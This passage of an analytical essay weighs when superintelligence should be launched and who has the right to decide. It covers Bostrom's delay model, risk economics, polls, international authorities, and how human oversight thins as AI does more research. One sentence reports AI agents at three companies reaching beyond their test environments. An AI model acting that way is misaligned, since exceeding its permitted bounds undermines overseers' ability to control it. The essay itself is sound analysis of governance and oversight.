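Next he supposes that life after superintelligence would be twice as good, which further increases the potential gain. Finally he allows for the diminishing value of extra years, since ten more matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. Each row in the table below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

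| Assumption added | Highest risk at which launching now beats never | Best delay: 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | None | 14 years |
| 3% discount | 44% | 2.6 years | 11 years | 29 years | 76 years |
| Life twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | None | 27 years |
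| Diminishing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 32 years |

The 97% figure no longer holds after the first change. For a 50% risk that falls slowly, the best delay under the four sets of values is zero, 29 years, zero and 4.4 years, although all four sets are fairly ordinary. The results vary less for low risks. If the risk starts at 5% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is zero in every version.

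These are averages, and some people can wait longer than others. The old and the sick may die during a delay, and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom therefore argues that anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off should prefer an earlier date. He also finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though they are younger on average.

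One could object that people who reach seventy have had a full life, so the young deserve priority, which would favour a much later date. Bostrom replies that people tire of old age mostly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remedy. He adds that even under present conditions, more than two-thirds of the hospital patients over 80 in one study would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

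His argument from the worst off relies on a weaker premise, that they would get the treatment. One LessWrong reader asked how the calculation would change if only about 3,000 billionaires lived to 1,400. Average life expectancy would hardly change, and the poor would have taken the risk without benefiting.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers first build a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, developers are five years from building it, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then 25% for a year, and slowly after that. Those first 16 months would cut the remaining risk by nearly half, a reduction that would take more than 12 years at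 the earlier rate.

The best pause before full deployment would then be about nine months if the risk starts at 20%, 16 months if it starts at 50%, and five years if it starts at 95%. If people could also speed up the earlier research, those who face a 20% risk should get the capability as soon as possible and then pause for 16 months, advice Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would still launch 3.7 years earlier than if they had neither hurried nor paused.

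He also considers safety tests during the pause. Developers who can learn from tests do better with a rule than with a date fixed in advance. The rule lets them launch early if the system keeps passing and makes them wait if it keeps failing.

The advice to hurry is good only if somebody pauses at the end. Bostrom thinks the leading developer is at most a few months ahead, so it could not take a nine-month pause without losing its lead. If competition prevented the pause, hurrying would only have meant years less safety research. The plan also depends on a system being fairly harmless until its developers deploy it. This is doubtful because AI agents at three companies reached beyond their test environments in the summer of 2026.

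Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. A pause with an exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes, and one that only some countries observed could move it to the least cooperative countries. Developers might save up better chips and methods during a pause and use them all at once when it ended. Or a pause might never end, because the public had come to hate the technology or because each generation of leaders put off the risk. He is most comfortable with a pause in which a leading company uses up its own lead, since that kind ends by itself when a rival catches up.

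A LessWrong reader objected that most of these describe failed pauses, and so are no argument against a successful one. That is true, but a government considering a pause can't guarantee that it will succeed. It has to weigh the benefits of a good pause against the chance of a bad one, and Bostrom doesn't estimate that chance.

### Does extra time make AI safer?

All these delays depend on how fast safety research reduces the risk. The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured that rate. The AI Futures Project guesses that AI development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that strict limits on risk could lower this to about 40%. Gan treats those limits as a one-year pause and calculates that, for the guess to be right, each month of safety research must remove 8.3% of all later danger. The fall from 75%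 to 40% is an input to Gan's model, so it is not evidence that a pause would work. If safety research were half as productive, the same formula would give a risk of 57% after the year's pause.

If the risk falls by 8.3% a month, it falls by about 64% a year, faster than the 50% that Bostrom calls brisk. With a starting risk of 75% and a 64% annual fall, the best delay in his simplest model is about 3.4 years, even though the model counts only living people. Surveys that Gan cites found that AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were 5 to 10%. If those estimates are right and the risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay is zero. People with the same values can therefore prefer dates years apart because they disagree about how large the risk is and how fast it will fall.

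Gan also argues for pausing early rather than late, because what researchers learn early protects every later model and a late pause can't undo a catastrophe that has already happened. In Gan's main policy, a company puts all its computing power into safety research for a year and then resumes development on its old schedule. That would leave an 8% risk of catastrophe, even if safety research were about 30% less productive than the AI Futures Project's guess implies. But customers would get no computing power for 30 months, which a company could hardly survive without help.

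### People who are not yet born

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live. If humanity could one day settle other star systems, every year of delay would prevent an enormous number of possible lives, but extinction would prevent all of them. If a good future would last a billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk is as bad as a ten-million-year delay, because each loses a hundredth of that future on average. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being should therefore care much more about safety than speed. Bostrom already acknowledged in that essay that speed matters more if only existing people count, because they may die before the benefits arrive.

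Even on the impersonal view, waiting is risky, because something else might destroy humanity first. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce the total risk of extinction if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined, and tends to increase it otherwise.

Bostrom's formula can be adapted to count only humanity's long-term survival by replacing the ordinary death rate with *d*, the yearly chance that something other than AI ends humanity. The risk to accept at launch is then *d* / (*d* + *r*), where *r* is the rate at which the risk from AI falls. If *d* is 0.1% and the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, the risk to accept is about 0.9%, compared with 19% when only living people count. Starting from a 20% risk, the best delay is 29 years instead of eight months. If *d* is 1%, the best delay is about eight years.

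In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long people should keep using an AI that makes them richer but might kill them all. If the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of ending the world, it is worth using until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption (10% divided by 1%). Jones starts with a year of life worth about six times a year's consumption.

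The result depends on how much people value extra wealth when they are already rich. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their well-being (log utility), a year of life becomes worth ten times consumption after 40 years. By then people are about 50 times richer and have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. If well-being instead approaches a ceiling as people get richer, Jones finds that they should be far more cautious. Under a standard version of that assumption (a risk aversion of 2), they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. Jones extends the finding to a singularity, where, on the same figures, even infinite wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

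The result changes again if AI also lengthens lives, because extra years lose their value more slowly than extra wealth. Bostrom notes that Jones's planner then accepts much more risk. Most of the case for hurrying therefore depends on medical benefits, and would weaken if doctors could slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts this, and thinks a 50-year delay might make sense if people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. One LessWrong reader complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is.

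Jones's model gives little weight to the later generations who would never exist if humanity went extinct. A commenter on *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* objected that it therefore "massively overvalues options that risk extinction". How much those generations count depends partly on discounting. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an endless future outweighs any finite one if later years count as much as present ones, but if later years are discounted, faster growth now can outweigh even certain extinction later.

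People now alive also have good reason to pay for safety. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million. From this, Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual economic output per person.

### Should such a calculation guide anyone?

On LessWrong, Jan Kulveit objected that life-years don't measure everything ordinary people want. People also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. He added that in the surgery comparison, a planner decides when to operate without asking the patient.

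Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, but replied that they love their parents as well as their children, so concern for relatives could favour either an earlier or a later date. He said that he was defending the person-affecting view only as one part of a more plausible mixture. He also distinguished the question of which date serves which interests from that of who ought to decide.

Another critic, habryka, found the person-affecting view too implausible to be useful. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on living citizens than on the distant future, so the person-affecting view describes their behaviour better than strict impartiality towards everyone who might ever live. habryka granted that people care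 less about future generations, but pointed out that this is very different from not caring whether there are any. habryka's argument is stronger on this point, because Bostrom's calculation gives no weight to humanity's survival after everyone now alive has died, and hardly anyone would accept that.

Giving even a little weight to future generations makes a large difference to the best date. The reader who corrected Bostrom's table also assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their expected lifespan would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk of killing everyone would fall from 19% to about 6%.

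The same reader asked whether anyone would kill 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom's simplest model treats that as equivalent to a 97% chance of killing everyone. He replied that the model shows only which choice raises life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people may be morally different from letting a risky technology go ahead. That is a reasonable defence, but it means that basing a policy on the model's results would require a good deal of further moral argument. The paper states that its analysis doesn't support any particular policy.

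The table below applies the simplest model to several groups, assuming that the risk falls by 10% a year and that all years count equally.

| Whose interests count | Best delay from 20% risk | From 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with 10 years left to live | None | 4 months |
| The average person alive today | 8 months | 9 years |
| Someone with 60 years left to live | 4 years | 13 years |
| Living people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations | 11 years | 20 years |
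| Everyone who might ever live, if other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year | 29 years | 38 years |

The model's longer delays are the least certain, because safety research may not keep improving at the same rate for decades. But the groups would disagree about the best date even if everyone knew exactly how dangerous AI was and how quickly it was getting safer, because the best date depends on whose interests count. The model doesn't determine how much weight to give each group.

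## Who would have the right to decide?

Any choice of date puts some people's interests ahead of others', so it matters who makes the choice. A handful of company leaders now have most of the power to delay a frontier model, but that power doesn't give them standing, meaning a rightful claim to take part in the decision. Philosophers have proposed several grounds for standing, and who may approve a dangerous training run depends on which ground is used.

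Suppose a company is about to start a technological singularity. Its own researchers think there is a 5% chance that the new model will kill everyone, and expect it to cure most diseases if it doesn't. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction from superintelligence are often around 5%. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a 5% risk comes to 410 million expected deaths. If the company has 5,000 employees, they make up fewer than one in a million of the people it endangers.

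### Four grounds for a say

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The idea goes back to a maxim of Roman law that what touches all needs the approval of all. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, attributes the principle's appeal to a basic intuition about what democracy is for: people with no say in decisions that significantly affect them are at the mercy of forces they can hardly control.

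The Australian National University philosopher Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, applied the principle of affected interests to the question of who should have a vote. A group can't settle this by voting, because somebody must first decide who may take part in that vote. Most countries take their borders as given, though many of those borders resulted from wars and royal marriages. Goodin argued that shared territory matters mainly because neighbours' interests tend to be linked, so affected interests are the better test.

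But whom a decision affects depends on what the voters choose, which depends on who votes. Goodin concluded that the electorate has to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Since almost any decision might affect almost anyone, this comes close to giving everybody a vote on everything everywhere. That is hard to accept for a local parking scheme but much more reasonable for a training run that might kill everyone.

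The all-subjected principle is narrower. It gives people a say in a rule because they have to obey it. A Ghanaian tax law may cost an exporter in Togo money, but only people under Ghana's authority get to vote on it. American law permits or forbids an American company's training run, so on this principle a Kenyan has no vote despite being in as much danger as a Californian. Some philosophers read "subjected" more broadly, to cover anyone under a power they can't escape, which would give the Kenyan a vote.

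A stricter view is that nobody may expose another person to serious danger without that person's consent. A surgeon, for example, needs the patient's own consent, and a majority vote of the ward can't replace it. Applying this rule to every risk would make ordinary life impossible, because drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson therefore allows people to impose risks on one another within a fair system that works to everyone's advantage. Pedestrians accept traffic partly because they also take buses and receive deliveries. The training run would have trouble passing this test, because its 5% risk is more than 300 times the average person's yearly chance of dying on the road, and the company would collect most of the profit.

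Sharing the gains would make the run fairer to the Kenyan, but she still wouldn't have had any say in it. In *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn list considerations that deserve extra weight in AI policy because of superintelligence's distinctive features. One is that everyone should get a share of the benefits, as compensation for a risk that others imposed on them. They acknowledge that turning their list into concrete policies needs more work.

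A final view, which philosophers call epistocracy, is that the people who know most should decide. Plato compared a state to a ship, where it would be foolish to let the sailors fight over the helm when only one person aboard understands navigation.

| Principle | Whose agreement the company needs | Is a licence from its own elected government enough? | Is a 60% "yes" in a world vote enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
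| All affected | Everyone the run might harm or benefit | No | Yes |
| All subjected (narrow reading) | People bound by the law that permits it | Yes | Unnecessary |
| Individual consent | Each person at risk | No | No, because 40% refused |
| Rule by the knowledgeable | Those best able to judge | Only if they advise it | No |

### The companies that build it

People don't normally ask the world's permission to do research. If inventors needed approval from everyone they might harm, they would build very little, and a company knows its own model better than any outsider does. This is a good defence of most research, because a court can make a company pay for damage afterwards. It fails for the 5% run because an extinction would leave nobody to pay, and even a much smaller catastrophe could cost more than the company owns.

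In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Karpf (2026) responds to Amodei's first essay on slowing down and makes a case against him in particular among company leaders. Karpf accepts that Amodei sincerely believes what he writes, but thinks his commercial ambitions come first. Anthropic was ahead in the race and about to sell shares to the public, and Karpf writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He thinks all the proposals in the essay benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei will revise them if they get in the company's way.

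Much of Karpf's argument concerns embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that they wouldn't be independent if Anthropic's investors paid them, and that they would end up applying for jobs at Anthropic if they earned a fifth of what the employees beside them earn. He expects something like the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved misleading accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001.

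Later events partly support Karpf. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative, which a bank could not do to its supervisor. But Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself was already doubtful in September, because Amodei had called in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. In November Anthropic delayed a training run at its own expense. Still, none of this gives Amodei the right to set the pace for everyone else. Even a selfless chief executive would be choosing a level of risk for 8.2 billion people who can't dismiss him.

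### Experts

Whether the chance of catastrophe is 5% or 0.5% is a technical question, and most voters have no experience training AI models. Certifying aircraft also requires technical judgment, and passengers are glad to leave it to engineers.

AI experts agree with each other much less than aircraft engineers do. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of over 2,700 researchers in which 38% to 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. So whoever chose the experts could determine the answer.

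Even if they all agreed on 5%, they would have measured the risk without showing that it is acceptable. That depends on what people want to gain and how much danger they will accept to get it. A cardiologist can tell a patient that an operation has a 5% death rate, but the patient still decides whether to have it. The philosopher David Estlund calls inferring authority from greater knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy".

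Experts may also want different things from other people. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults in which people who worked in AI or machine learning were the group most likely to support unrestricted development, at 52%. There can't have been many of them in the sample, so the figure is rough, and even more of them supported heavy regulation. (Many people in the survey supported more than one approach.)

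This suggests a limited role for experts. They could have the authority to forbid a run that is too dangerous by a standard others have set, but not to set the standard themselves.

### National governments

A government can make laws, compel people to hand over evidence and send police to a data centre. If it is democratic, voters can remove it for choosing badly. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, argued that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

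But each government answers only to its own people. About 4% of humanity lives in the United States, so an American licence for the 5% run would impose the risk on 24 foreigners for every American. The political theorists Fung and Gray describe people who feel they should have a say in a decision because it profoundly affects them, but find that territorial democracy gives them no way to influence it. China's government has an even weaker claim, because its citizens can't vote it out.

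Americans don't much trust their own politicians on AI either. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, 23% trusted the Democrats to handle AI better, 21% trusted the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). This distrust makes it harder for a president to claim that voters have agreed to a gamble, though it doesn't cancel the government's authority.

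### An international authority

Some of the people building superintelligence have asked for an international body to supervise them. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Altman and two colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that they expected the world to eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The new authority could inspect any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power, demand audits and restrict deployment. They also suggested that governments could merge the leading efforts into one project, or agree on a limit to how much AI could improve each year.

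The three wanted the public in every country to set the limits and default behaviour of AI systems democratically, but admitted that they didn't know how to arrange this. Under their plan, the authority would therefore have powers but not yet a democratic mandate.

An international body could represent many more of the people at risk than any one government can, depending on its voting rules. If each country had one vote, as in the UN General Assembly, a citizen of Tuvalu would count for more than 100,000 times as much as a citizen of India. The Security Council usually makes the UN's binding decisions, and the United States and China can each veto them. An authority that relied on the Council could not overrule either of these countries, which lead in AI.

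The IAEA's record is mixed. Its inspectors have monitored civilian nuclear plants since the early 1960s, but North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. The agency could only report what had happened and leave the response to governments.

Burnham's proposal is less ambitious. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

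- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The company in the example could publish its 5% estimate, let outside experts confirm it and start training. Nobody has yet agreed the details that would determine whether this breaks the first guardrail. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month, but the four points include no rule on who may approve a training run or whether anyone has to.

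The G20 also leaves out Pakistan and Bangladesh, which together have more people than the United States. According to Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026), Burnham will not host the summit in Manchester until November 2027. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers that year. But Barker thinks Burnham's timetable could shift dramatically.

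### Everyone, by vote or by deputies

If everyone is at risk, the most obvious answer is to ask everyone. A world referendum would be slow and expensive, and billions of people live under governments that don't hold free elections. A cheaper method is to draw deputies by lot, give them time to hear evidence, and let them decide. In 2021 organisers of a "Global Assembly" on climate change chose 100 people from around the world this way. The assembly's conclusions had no legal force, but it showed that the method is practical.

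The harder problem is what a majority may do to a minority. If 60% of humanity voted for the 5% run, the other 40% would face the same danger. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argues that ideally there would be no limit on who gets a vote, but that the logic of democracy itself limits what people may vote on. A run that might kill everyone plausibly falls outside those limits, because a catastrophe would end all future voting. If so, voters could refuse the run but never approve it.

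It is also unclear whether everyone should have an equal vote. *The All Affected Principle*, by Angell and Huseby, discusses giving people more weight on a decision the more it affects them. It also discusses a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everybody the same total number of votes, to use on whichever decisions they like. For the training run, weighting votes by stakes would cause endless argument. A healthy 20-year-old has more years to lose than a dying patient, but the patient loses far more if the cure doesn't come. With equal votes, nobody has to settle whose stakes are higher.

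The best-known proposal to ask the public is the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. More than 50,000 people had signed when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported on it.

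The two conditions combine rule by the knowledgeable with a public say, and give scientists and the public a veto each. The 5% run would fail the first condition. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell calling the Statement "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". The Statement goes further than that, because the public could refuse even a system that scientists agreed was safe. It also does not specify how much support is "strong", or which public has to give it.

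### What the polls show

"Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," said Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, at the launch. "We did." The survey, which the institute commissioned from Bryson Gillette, covered only Americans. It ran online from 29 September to 5 October 2025 and had a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents read that "superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that it had both supporters and critics. They then considered lists of benefits and risks.

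Of the respondents, 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Of the whole sample, 30% chose never. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because about 11% were content with normal business processes, which at present amount to a race, and another 16% had mixed or uncertain views. At the same time, 58% considered ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to build superhuman AI.

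Poll results depend heavily on wording. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% favoured an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. A year later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked a national sample of adults to choose among four paces for American AI companies. Only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. Many people who would accept a pause apparently prefer a slowdown when that is an option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans want to slow AI without stopping it.

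Several polls indicate that the public doesn't want companies to decide alone. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In another September 2026 survey, 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building AI that is smarter than people at nearly everything, "including scientific research, strategy, and persuasion" (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

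People agree less on who should decide instead. Balara (2025) reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that eight in ten registered voters wanted a careful approach, but voters disagreed on who should regulate AI. In Bryson Gillette's survey, international scientific organisations came first and national regulators a close second. Technology companies came fourth, though people who knew least about AI put them first.

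A poll can show that a claim of public support is false, and these polls make it hard for any company to say that Americans have agreed to the 5% run. But they can't authorise a ban either. The respondents had a few minutes to answer and no chance to question experts, and none of them is accountable for the result. American adults are also only about 3% of humanity. Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of 1,300 likely voters backed a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. That support gave Congress a reason to pass the ban, but it would still need a vote in Congress to become law.

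### People not yet born, and AI systems

Everyone who might live after us has a great deal at stake in the 5% run, but none of them can vote. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, the philosopher Tännsjö argues that this is no problem for the all-affected principle, because we can't affect people several generations from now. A well-known argument supports this counterintuitive claim. Large decisions change who meets whom and when they have children, so a different policy on AI today would mean that different people are alive in 2150. Nobody alive then could complain that we had made them worse off, because under a different policy they wouldn't have existed.

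Even if Tännsjö is right that future people have no claim to a vote, extinction may be bad for reasons beyond its harm to the living. One can think it matters that humanity continues without thinking that particular unborn people have rights. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations, who advises public bodies but can't overrule them. A deputy for future people with a veto over AI would be hard to hold to account, because the people represented could never object.

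If AI systems turn out to have interests, the all-affected principle gives no obvious reason to exclude them. Bostrom and colleagues count the interests of digital minds among the things AI policy should protect. But giving AI systems votes would be reckless, because a company could make a million copies of a model overnight and train them all to vote as the company wants. The law could protect AI systems from cruelty, as it protects animals, without giving them a say in whether to build their successors.

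In an address at the Vatican on 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned against giving AI systems any rights or legal personhood. InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) sums up his position in its headline as "machines are instruments, not persons". He fears that personhood would obscure human responsibility. If a model were legally a person, the company in the example might blame it for the catastrophe the company had decided to risk. That is a strong argument against letting AI take the blame, whether or not AI can suffer. Leo also said that the "most urgent" task is to find international institutions that can put ethical principles for AI into practice, according to the Associated Press's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026).

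### Stopping without consent

Individual consent can't settle by itself whether to allow the 5% run. Anyone who objects that nobody consented to the run has to explain why a ban is different, since nobody has asked the patients who would die waiting for a cure whether they agree to wait. If both options need everyone's consent, neither is permissible, yet one of them has to happen.

One reply is that a company that causes a catastrophe does harm, while a government that imposes a pause merely fails to help. Most people think it is worse to push someone into a river than to not throw them a rope. But a ban also stops others from helping. Its defenders can answer that the help it blocks has a 5% chance of killing everyone.

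The numbers don't all point the same way. About 124 million people die every two years. Suppose, generously, that the training run would save all of them if it went well. If a two-year pause cut the risk from 5% to 2%, it would prevent an expected 246 million deaths, about twice as many as it cost. If it cut the risk only to 4%, it would prevent 82 million and do more harm than good. (These figures count lives rather than years of life, and ignore later generations.)

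Regardless of these estimates, a pause has the advantage that people can end it if they change their minds, whereas nobody could reverse an extinction. But ending a pause would not bring back the people who died during it, which is a reason to prefer a short pause with a fixed end to an open-ended one.

So a ban needs justification just as the run does, but that doesn't give the company the right to decide. If both choices impose something on everyone, whoever has the best claim to act for everyone should decide, and a government or an assembly chosen by lot has a better claim than a firm that profits from one of the choices.

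### A body strong enough to enforce a ban

OpenAI argued in the same article where it called for an international authority that stopping superintelligence altogether would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and might fail even then. A commenter on an essay in the online magazine Persuasion argued that to keep everyone from building superintelligence, some institution would have to define it, identify violators and enforce the rules, so attempts to get rid of ultimate power may "recreate an ultimate authority somewhere else".

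How dangerous that authority would be depends on what it has to watch. At first it might only need to track advanced chips and inspect large data centres, which would be intrusive for a few companies but hardly noticeable for anyone else. The IAEA has inspected nuclear plants for decades without threatening to become a world government, largely because it has no army and relies on governments for its money. For the same reason, it couldn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. An AI authority with the force to shut down an American or Chinese data centre against that country's will would be new, and it is hard to see who could restrain it.

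Surveillance would also have to grow. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.3 × 10²² after five years. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips could do that in a little over three weeks, and a group that small would escape monitoring under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. A ban on AI research would slow these efficiency gains, but inspectors would have to watch what researchers write and discuss, which is more intrusive than counting chips.

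Some precautions would make an enforcer less dangerous. Governments could have one body inspect and another decide on penalties, and require both to seek a new mandate every few years. They could also forbid the enforcer to train models or keep the chips it confiscates, since otherwise it might become the most powerful AI developer. These rules would hold only as long as the major powers wanted them to. Having no enforcer would also be dangerous, because a company that built superintelligence first might have more power than any inspectorate.

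The objection is therefore strongest against a permanent ban. Inspectors would need access to some very large buildings to enforce a two-year pause, but they might eventually need access to ordinary offices and homes to enforce a fifty-year ban.

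## Could people still govern AI once it does most of the research?

If no ban holds, or if people choose to go ahead, AI may come to do most of the research behind its own successors. People would still have to decide how fast the research may run, who may use the best systems, and what to do about the weapons and medicines those systems invent. Kaplan writes that, because alignment is so uncertain, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". That leaves room for recursive self-improvement with oversight, provided people can follow the research well enough to oversee it.

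### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that once AI can replace human researchers, it will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They start by comparing the growth of human research effort, about 4% a year, with that of AI research effort, about 25-fold a year. AI research effort grows this fast because running a model of a given ability gets ten times cheaper each year and companies have 2.5 times as many chips to run it on.

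They call this 600 times as fast, comparing a yearly rise of 2,400% with one of 4%. Measured by doublings, the gap is roughly 80-fold, since human research effort doubles about every 18 years and AI research effort about every two and a half months. AI's growth hardly affects total research effort while AI does little of the research, but once AI does as much as all human researchers together, the total grows almost as fast as AI's effort.

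Fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require research effort to double roughly every year, which is also MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure. In the usual equation for research, technology advances with the total amount of research ever done. If effort grows by 4% a year, the next hundred years will bring about 1,250 times as much research as this year, all of which would have to be done in ten years.

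Their conservative scenario begins when AI matches human researchers, and assumes that training runs stop growing and that AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over ten years, which is enough for more than 300 years of progress at today's pace. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the growth needed for a century's progress from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which the scenario still exceeds by a factor of a thousand.

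The allowance for experiments is a guess, though, and the estimate depends heavily on it. If waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover takes a tenth of the time needed for a discovery, even instant thinking would speed up the discovery only tenfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress is an average over many fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while medicine lags. They add that AI could put an enormous amount of thought into designing each experiment. If they are right, the century's progress will be very uneven, and AI research, which is mostly software, will be among the first fields to speed up.

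To show what this might be like, they compress the years 1925 to 2025 into a decade. Astronauts reach the Moon in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a very different and much riskier course.

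People's thinking wouldn't speed up along with technology, so history wouldn't simply play out the same way sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining that technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Institutions would have the same trouble. In the 40 months that the EU AI Act took, technology would advance as far as it now does in 33 years.

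### How human decisions thin out

People can also lose influence by delegating. OpenAI's figure for August 2026 is 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. At that ratio, an employee who did nothing but check the agents would have about two and a half hours to review each workday of agent effort. If the agents' work grew 25-fold in a year, the employee would have about six minutes, and after another year of the same growth, 15 seconds. Long before then, people would have to let other AI systems check the work and read summaries of what those systems found.

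In a June 2026 study of about 400,000 coding sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. This division keeps people in charge if the plan contains the important choices. In research it often doesn't, because the decision to rerun one odd result and ignore another can determine what a company believes about its model. The study covered interactive sessions, where a person is present by design, so it doesn't show how much agents decide when they work alone.

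As people delegate more of the research to AI, fewer of them understand the system. Someone who has never had to work out why a training run failed has little basis for doubting an AI's explanation. In one of the futures Anthropic described in June, AI does much of AI development while people still set the direction, and companies of 100 people do the work of organisations of 100,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Each employee would be responsible for the work of 1,000 people today, and far fewer people could notice a mistake or refuse to go along with it.

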